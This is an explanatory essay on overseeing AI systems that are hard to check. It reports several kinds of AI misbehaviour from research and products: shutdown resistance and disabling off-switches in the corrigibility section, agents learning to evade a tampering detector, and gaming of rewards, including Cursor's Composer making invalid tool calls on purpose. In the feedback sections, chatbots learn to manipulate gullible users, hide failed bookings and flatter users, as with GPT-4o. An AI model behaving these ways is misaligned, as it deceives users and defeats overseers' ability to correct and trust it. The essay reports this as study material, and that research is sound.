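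The researchers then trained a detector on examples of tampering. It reduced the reward when tampering looked likely and ended the episode if the estimated probability passed 50%. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it eventually learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped the detector in 46%.

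### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues had more success with decoupled approval, which applies the idea of decoupled feedback to the agent's individual actions. It tries to remove the agent's gain from tampering without having to detect the tampering.

1. The agent draws two possible actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
2. It takes the first action. If that action tampers with the feedback, the next score will be wrong.
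3. A supervisor scores the second action, judging how good it would be overall, including its later consequences.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the score. The action the agent took gets no credit for it.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score arrives. In ordinary training, pressing the button gets 10 and working gets 1, so the agent learns to press the button. Suppose instead that the agent uses decoupled approval and currently chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it has just pressed the button, so the score is raised by 5 on average. Work then averages 6 and the button averages 5, so training favours work by the correct margin of 1.

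Uesato and colleagues proved that this arithmetic generalises for one common type of learning algorithm. If tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about, the expected training update is the same as it would be without tampering, and the supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues also proved that another type of algorithm eventually ranks actions as the supervisor would.

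| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. Agents trained on approval considered only the current step's score, so they had no reason to seek out blocks to move, although they often moved the ones they came across. Adding decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6% with the first type of algorithm, matching the rate for an agent that could not gain by tampering, and from 26% to 12% with the second.

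The supervisor in these experiments was a program that had learned from the true rewards. A human would find the job harder, because it involves judging actions that the agent never takes.

The guarantee fails if the corruption depends on the question. Suppose the button adds 10 only to answers about the button. Pressing the button then averages 5 and working averages 1, so the agent learns to press it. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

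Chatbot answers are an awkward case for decoupled approval because the rater has to read an answer to score it. A misleading answer therefore corrupts the rater's judgment whether or not the chatbot gave that answer to a user. The persuasive wrong answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues could still earn high scores.

### Removing the reason to resist correction

An agent may also gain by preventing its developers from changing its goal or shutting it down, because either would make it less likely to achieve its current goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to remove this gain. A goal is "corrigible" if it gives an agent no reason to avoid changes made through a proper channel.

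Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 to it, and a person watching intends to stop it. The agent can comply with the request to stop, for a payoff of 0, or ignore it, for a payoff of 10. It can also unplug the off-switch, which reduces its payoff by 2 and leaves it with 8. If the designers only make it impossible to ignore requests, the agent's best choice is to unplug the switch.

Hudson instead lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, but removes its reason to refuse. The agent's reward for each action is the value that action would be expected to have if the agent refused updates, even when it accepts them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, and gets a small bonus for accepting.

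| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation, with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Carry on and accept | 0 | 11 |
| Unplug the switch and refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Unplug the switch and accept | 8 | 9 |

Unplugging now wastes 2, and accepting is always worth 1 more than refusing. This works more like compensation than an adverse inference, because the agent receives credit as if the interruption would not happen, and it does not depend on catching anyone. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that does not value its own preservation as an end in itself, and that under a further condition the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives. Resistance must still have some downside for the agent, because the transformed goal gives it no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when blocking has no downside.

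Hudson tested this on a small grid where agents had to cross tiles that could shut them down. The shutdown signal came only 90% of the time. Transformed agents accepted a legitimate shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the grid and 92% in another, which is about as often as possible. The other agents accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. In one of the versions, agents that could not refuse a shutdown disabled the tile in about 80% of runs, as expected from the off-switch example.

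Rewarding agents for accepting updates is a simpler remedy, but the right size of reward is hard to set. In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and some of the fruit triggered an update. When the reward for accepting updates was large, agents often ignored the fruit beside them and went looking for the kind that triggered an update.

The proof covers agents that pursue a goal, which may not describe every trained model. In *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a less formal account, Hudson replies that the transformed rewards reinforce accepting updates whether or not a model pursues a goal. A later version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, extends the tests to language models writing code. These models also accepted shutdown and changes of goal, but they received the transformed goal in their instructions rather than through training.

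An agent's willingness to accept an update does not make the update good. If developers base a correction on corrupted ratings, a corrigible agent will accept it as readily as it would accept a sound correction.

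## How do courts treat experts and machines they cannot check?

A lawyer could have questioned Sylvia Crawford usefully because everyone in a courtroom understands what it means for a witness to shut her eyes during a stabbing. An expert witness is harder to question. A toxicologist testifies because the judge and jury don't know toxicology, yet the judge must decide whether the toxicologist's method is sound enough for the jury to hear about it. A computer program creates the same difficulty, and nobody can cross-examine it.

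### Ask the field, or ask the judge?

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted the jury to hear that he had passed an early lie detector test, which tracked his blood pressure as he answered questions. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to allow the evidence, holding that a scientific technique must "have gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

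Under this test the judge only has to find out what specialists think of a technique, without needing to understand it. The test excludes sound methods that are too new for specialists to have accepted. The judge also has to choose which specialists to consult. Dentists who compare bite marks for a living mostly accept that bite marks can identify a person, while a statistician might ask how often two people leave marks that look alike.

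In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts. The case was *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, an earlier round of the Bendectin lawsuit that Judge Kozinski decided in 1995. The Court read Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert testimony, as requiring judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. It suggested several factors, none of them decisive:

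- whether anyone can test the theory and has done so, which the Court linked to "falsifiability", the idea that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong
- whether other scientists have reviewed the work and a journal has published it
- how often the technique gives wrong answers, and whether standards control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it

Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what falsifiability meant here, and suspected that some federal judges would be too. He feared that the ruling would turn judges into "amateur scientists". In 1999 the Court nevertheless extended the judge's duty to experts who aren't scientists, such as engineers. Many states also adopted *Daubert*, while others kept *Frye*.

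### Did judges understand the factors?

Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers*. About nine in ten supported the role that *Daubert* gave them. But when asked to explain how they would apply the *Daubert* factors, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. They did far better on peer review and general acceptance, and they gave the most weight to general acceptance, the one factor that *Daubert* had kept from *Frye*.

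The survey measured what judges knew without help, but in a real case lawyers would explain in writing what an error rate is and point out flaws in the other side's experts. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) came closer to a real decision by giving 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that one side wanted to use in a lawsuit. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor publication in a reviewed journal reliably affected whether judges would admit the evidence. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, they could check the judges' decisions against a known answer, which real trials lack.

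### Did the change of test alter outcomes?

Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, tested indirectly whether the choice between the two standards matters. A defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* is harder on plaintiffs' experts, defendants in states that use *Frye* have an extra reason to move. Connecticut's courts switched to *Daubert* in 1997 while neighbouring New York kept *Frye*, so defendants in Connecticut should have started moving cases less often relative to those in New York. Cheng and Yoon found no sign of such a change. Their method depends on what lawyers expected, but lawyers with money at stake have good reason to notice if one test is stricter.

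Groscup and colleagues (2002) examined almost 700 criminal appeals and found that courts admitted expert testimony about as often after *Daubert* as before. But in federal civil cases, Dixon and Gill (2001) at RAND found that for some years after the decision judges looked harder at reliability and excluded a larger share of the challenged evidence.

The legal scholar Michael Risinger compared civil and criminal cases in 2000. Civil defendants, often companies, won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the prosecution's experts, even though the same factors applied to both. Companies can afford rival experts who explain to the judge what is wrong with a study, and many criminal defendants can't, so the factors may have helped mainly when someone else did the scientific work for the judge. Judges may also be more reluctant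 to weaken a prosecution than a civil suit.

### What scientists found when they checked

Prosecutors had used fingerprints, bite marks, hairs and bullet markings for decades, so judges had many earlier rulings to rely on. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed these methods. It concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem.

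Many forensic methods for comparing samples depend on an examiner's judgement, which nobody can inspect. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama therefore proposed judging these methods by "black-box" studies, in which researchers who know the true source of each sample give examiners many pairs to compare and count the mistakes.

| Method | What the council found in 2016 |
|---|---|
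| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture | Valid |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with more errors than jurors probably expect |
| Bullet markings | Only one properly designed study, so not yet established |
| Bite marks | Not valid, and unlikely to become so |

In one fingerprint study, examiners wrongly declared a match 6 times in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people, about 1 in 600. In another, they did so 42 times in 995 comparisons, about 1 in 24, although most of those mistakes may have been clerical. Fingerprint examiners had long testified that their error rate was zero or close to it.

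The council's standard is much easier for a judge to apply than falsifiability, because a judge who can't compare two fingerprints can still understand an error rate of 42 in 995. But the Justice Department rejected the council's recommendations, and most courts kept admitting the methods, sometimes with limits on how strongly the examiner could state a conclusion.

### Why did Rule 702 change again in 2023?

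A 2000 amendment to Rule 702 required an expert to have sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts and lawyers then treated these requirements as matters of weight. If an expert had too little data, the judge let the jury hear the expert anyway and left the other side to point out the shortage.

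Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated expressly that the party offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements. A judge who can't tell whether the expert's method is reliable must therefore exclude the testimony. Making this clear may matter more than helping judges recognise a reliable method, which the amendment doesn't do, because judges often can't tell.

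### A computer that courts assumed was right

English law took the opposite approach to computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. This was not hard. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the country's highest court let a store detective who was not a computer expert vouch for a shop's tills.

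The Law Commission, a public body that recommends legal reforms, proposed repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that most computer errors were obvious or came from people entering the wrong data, which the section did nothing to prevent. It also argued that compliance was becoming harder as systems grew more complex. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. They had applied this presumption to devices such as traffic lights, whose faults people can usually see.

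In the same period the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches generally had to repay any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded that they repay it and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting, usually as a private prosecutor. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data.

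Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that the system was at fault. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records that might show errors, but did not get what their expert needed. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

A defendant needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. It came out mainly through a civil claim by more than 500 subpostmasters. In 2019 the judge hearing the claim found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, and that the early version was "not remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. A 2024 Act quashed hundreds more.

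Section 69 might not have helped even if it had never been repealed. Fujitsu employees gave evidence in support of Horizon, and a test that a store detective could pass would probably not have stopped them. In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, Marshall and colleagues (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, made the more useful proposal that anyone relying on a complex system should hand over its records of known errors and its security audits at the start, before the other side has to prove anything.

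The presumption also ignored how cases reached court. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and that the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. The system is then right 99.99% of the time, but it still produces about 62 false shortfalls a year, and the Post Office investigates only branches with shortfalls. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 62, the computer is wrong in half the cases investigators see.

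Britain was still dealing with the consequences in 2026. The Ministry of Justice had asked in January 2025 for evidence on how courts should treat software records in criminal cases. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing about 100 further prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions brought for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) is a dashboard of the public inquiry's recommendations, last updated in October.

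### Proposed Rule 707

American rulemakers began to study AI evidence in 2023 and found a gap in Rule 702. If an expert uses a facial recognition program to reach an opinion, the expert must show that the program is reliable. But a police officer might testify that he pressed a button and the program identified the defendant. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to him, because he isn't offering an expert opinion.

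The federal advisory committee on evidence rules published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025. The draft would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

Supporters mainly wanted to stop lawyers from getting around Rule 702. The American College of Trial Lawyers argued that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny. Critics often said the committee should have written separate standards for machines, but Grimm and Grossman (2026) defended borrowing Rule 702's standards because judges and lawyers already know how to use them.

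Some opponents thought the draft too weak. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, argued that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several critics worried that listing conditions for AI evidence without an expert would show lawyers how to do without one. Others thought the draft unnecessary. One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) at a hearing that lawyers were unlikely ever to risk presenting such technical evidence without an expert.

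The Justice Department's representative said that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that the department would rather have no Rule 707. A federal public defender disagreed, saying her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents might need no expert, but said this changes when someone feeds the contents into an AI tool that infers who was working with whom.

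The committee had received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the text and postponed it to an autumn meeting where technical experts and practising lawyers could comment.

The revised version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would have to establish that it

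1. will help the jury or judge,
2. rests on sufficient facts or data,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced its answer, though in exceptional circumstances the judge could rely on other proof. Under the accompanying note, judges should in most cases exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party could still get the result admitted through an expert who describes how the developers trained the system and presents evidence such as studies showing a low error rate.

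"Reliable principles and methods" is the kind of phrase that gave judges trouble in Gatowski's survey. Some items in the draft note are much easier to check, including whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether anyone has validated it in circumstances like those of the case, and what records it keeps. A judge can find out whether an independent test took place without knowing how a neural network works. The item about records would have helped the subpostmasters a good deal.

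Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date on which any version could take effect at more than three years away.

### October 2026: can anyone show that a recording is fake?

The committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes, realistic recordings or images made with AI. Courts now admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises the people in it is usually enough. The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) would make this test stricter. The party challenging a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with AI. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

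The Justice Department's representative had already raised this problem in May, when she asked how anyone could make the first showing if nobody can detect a good deepfake. The panel in Boston made her question harder to dismiss. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a policy lawyer from OpenAI told the committee she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. A product director from Meta said that people can't tell recent fakes from real recordings.

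Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, had suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file or gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest concern the file's history and other outside evidence. Capra's list therefore depends little on a judge's ability to spot a fake by looking at it, but it favours whoever controls the records, as was the case with Horizon's error logs.

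It is also hard to say how common such fakes are. In a survey of federal trial judges early in 2026, only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, and the survey could not count fakes that nobody had challenged. One judge described a case in which fabricated recordings led to a person's indictment. The truth came out in court when the person who made the recordings was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved.

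The committee had also planned to discuss Rule 707 in the autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* presents the October event as a chance to consider whether either rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the rulemaking as stuck, with lawyers and judges objecting. Ontario was moving faster. On November 3, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's rules committee had drafted provisions on AI evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text that month.

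### Treating AI as an absent speaker

Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, a forthcoming article. His summary appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin thinks the existing rules deal well enough with forgeries and with experts who use AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a recent case of such an expert, who had used ChatGPT to help write his report and was in court to answer for it.

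Bellin worries about a gap in the rules for ordinary witnesses. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. The hearsay rule would normally exclude the same testimony about a neighbour's conclusion. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He argues that hearsay law already handles "the most complex machines of all", other people, and that its exceptions would separate the AI statements worth admitting from the rest.

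The committee had taken the opposite view. It thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can do that with a program. The committee described the remedy fairly, but being unable to cross-examine a program is also a reason for caution about its evidence. Courts treat a dead witness's statements as hearsay even though the witness can't be cross-examined either.

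Bellin's proposal has a practical advantage over Rule 707. The officer's remark about ChatGPT would be inadmissible by default, and the judge wouldn't have to assess a language model to exclude it.

The exceptions are a weaker part of the proposal. Many of them rest on theories about human honesty, such as the idea that shock leaves no time to invent a lie, and these have no obvious meaning for software. The exception for business records would fit better, but it could admit unreliable records because the opposing party has to show that a routine record is untrustworthy. Horizon's accounts were routine records, and its users couldn't show that they were wrong. How well the proposal works would therefore depend on how courts adapted each exception.

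### When the overseer knows less than the system

A person who rates the work of a more capable AI system is in much the same position as the judges in Gatowski's survey. Writing down what good work looks like doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to recognise it. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave two graders the same checklists, the weaker grader far more often gave credit that outside judges rejected.

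An overseer without a stronger grader could follow *Frye* and ask the field, which here might mean a panel of other AI models. That works only if the panel's members don't share mistakes, and Kohli's nine judges shared many. Presuming that the system works until someone proves otherwise takes even less effort, but Horizon's users had no way to prove that it didn't work.

The black-box study is the most promising of the courts' methods because it doesn't require understanding how the examiner or system reaches an answer. But it does require many trials. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, an overseer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake. A system, like a human rater, may also do better when it recognises a test. Fingerprint examiners in these studies usually know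 they are being tested.

Those studies could test the examiners without anyone better at comparing prints, because the researchers had collected the prints and recorded whose fingers made them. A developer can test a more capable system in the same way by planting a bug in a program, but no record of where an essay or a piece of moral advice came from would show whether it is good.

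## What has happened when AI developers filtered or ranked feedback?

A developer can apply a fixed specification by having a second model read the training data and discard whatever violates it. The second model acts like a judge ruling on admissibility, because the learning algorithm never receives the discarded data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried this on feedback from users who could be manipulated, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to testing an admissibility rule in training.

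### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Companies like ratings from ordinary users because they cost nothing to collect. Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot learns from such ratings by having language models play the users in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for something harmful, such as returning to a drug | Encourage it |
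| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking system always fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a loaded political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Each round of training had four steps:

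1. The chatbot held conversations that began in many different ways. Another model had written about 130,000 openings.
2. The model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot then started the next round.

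The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now well out of date. Its developer had trained it to be safe, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the conversations. Within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully, and this behaviour became steadily more extreme. In one conversation, it told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin before a food critic's visit was "a great idea". Three models from another family, one more than three times as large, also became much more harmful.

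### Two users in a hundred

In these runs every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win the user's approval. That assumption is reasonable for booking, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable therapy users with others who rewarded appropriate replies. They also gave the chatbot notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist.

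When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and behaved normally with the rest. One example compared two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible version to yell more often.

The chatbot could target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in the users who liked red. In another test, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

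An online post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. If 2% of a chatbot's million users were gameable, it would have 20,000 of them, which is plenty to learn from.

Standard safety tests did not reveal the problem. Higher scores in this table are worse.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy when answering questions | Sycophancy when commenting on work | Toxicity |
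|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| After therapy training, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| After therapy training, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After therapy training with safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on the tests, presumably because nothing in them suggested that a gullible person was asking. The safety examples made a chatbot look much safer than the original but hardly reduced the harm it did in therapy conversations.

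### What the filter caught and what it missed

For the filter, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a different model that they expected to judge better. It read conversations before training and vetoed the harmful ones. They tried several versions:

- a plain question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful
- the same question with a list of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2, which was roughly the harm the untrained chatbot already did in therapy conversations
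- the plain question again, but with the vetoed conversations kept as examples of what not to do

The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll (2024) reported some reduction in the therapy setting, a "pretty small" one in booking, and nothing drastic in the others.

In the booking setting, the filter caught false claims that a booking had gone through, and the chatbot stopped making them. Instead, it learned to discourage users from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The filtered chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see such errors and that hiding one was deception, but this didn't help much.

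The new behaviour is arguably worse than the lie, because a user who has decided to stay at home may never discover the failure, whereas one falsely told they have a ticket will find out at the door. Carroll compared the process to "whack a mole", because users still rewarded the chatbot for hiding failures and each filter removed only one way of hiding them.

In therapy and politics, the filter vetoed most of the harmful conversations, and the ones it let through were much milder. The chatbot still became harmful, and by the end of training the filter was vetoing nearly all of its therapy conversations.

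The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from the mild conversations. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to replies with a harm score of 1.9 and a thumbs-down to replies that score 1.1. Both pass a filter that removes anything above 2. The chatbot learns that users prefer the more harmful reply, and nothing in the data shows that this preference stops at 2. It can then produce replies that score 3 or 5, although its training data contained none. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example is not enough. The developer also has to make sure that users don't consistently rate slightly more harmful replies above slightly less harmful ones, which is much harder to check.

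The therapy filter would have been more useful after training. According to the post, it blocked most of the finished chatbot's harmful replies in therapy and politics, so a developer could have used it to screen replies before users saw them. It would have helped less in booking and advice, where it often missed harmful replies.

Someone in Carroll's audience asked whether developers could filter the users instead, by having a model identify the gameable ones so that training could leave them out. Carroll found the idea interesting but had no ready answer. In the therapy setting, this would remove the ratings that reward harm, but the chatbot would then get no feedback from the people it is most likely to hurt. Courts that refused whole classes of witnesses had a similar problem. In the booking setting, filtering users would achieve nothing, because every user is equally unable to see the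 error.

These experiments used a small filter and simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement every time. A stronger filter might have detected the trick with the subtitles, and real users are less consistent. The results are good evidence that a filter can fail in both ways, but they don't show how often it would.

### When it pays to be excluded

A filter has also failed in a commercial product. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and sometimes a call is invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when a task was hard, as AI Beat (2026) also describes.

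Suppose a successful edit gets a reward of 1, a failed edit gets −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. Attempting the edit then gets −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Training never rewarded broken calls directly, but each failed edit made real attempts less likely and other outputs more likely, and nothing made broken calls less likely.

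Composer in effect made the evidence against it inadmissible, as Bentham feared offenders would do. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer had also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and Cursor changed the reward to address that too.

Williams and colleagues tried much the same remedy by keeping vetoed conversations as bad examples, but it worked much less well, probably because a computer can check with certainty whether a tool call is valid, whereas their filter had to detect manipulation.

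### ChatGPT's flattering update

Developers can decide how much a source of feedback counts, as well as whether to accept it at all. OpenAI rewards its models for several things at once, including correct answers, safe answers and answers that users like. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT.

OpenAI finished releasing the resulting update on April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day, the company began restoring the previous version.

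OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update it describes used these ratings and also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

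A simple example shows how a modest extra signal could have such an effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.63. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.64, so training favours flattery even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

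OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new model.
- **Hands-on testing by experts.** OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. Some said the model "felt" slightly off.

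OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial was not fully independent of the training signal, because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users' preference for agreement had distorted the training signal, it would have distorted the trial in the same direction. The eyewitness test in *Manson* has the same weakness.

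The experts' unease was the best evidence OpenAI had, although it was the hardest to quantify. OpenAI said it would give more weight to expert testing, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that they got bad advice, but it would not help with the film festival, because a user who never learns about the failed booking has no reason to become dissatisfied.

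### A bias that leaves no trace in the data

A careful reader could have noticed the flattery, and perhaps the advice about subtitles too. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data in which a reader would find no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

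1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. It sometimes chooses cats far more often than it did before.

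Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation for the case where the teacher and student start as copies of the same model. Suppose a small change d in the teacher's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, gives it a preference for cats. This change also alters the teacher's number lists by about Jd, where J is a matrix describing how the lists respond to each parameter. In the simplest case, the first step of training a student to imitate these lists changes its parameters by about ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and d is η|Jd|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's other traits or leaves it where it was.

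The argument doesn't apply to a student that started with different parameters, and Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between such models. That suggested a simple precaution of using data only from models of a different origin. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer also occurred between unrelated models, though it was weaker. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

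| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for small Pythia models. The last row is for pairs of one Pythia model and one OLMo model. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared origin, though a shared origin makes it much stronger. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came only after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

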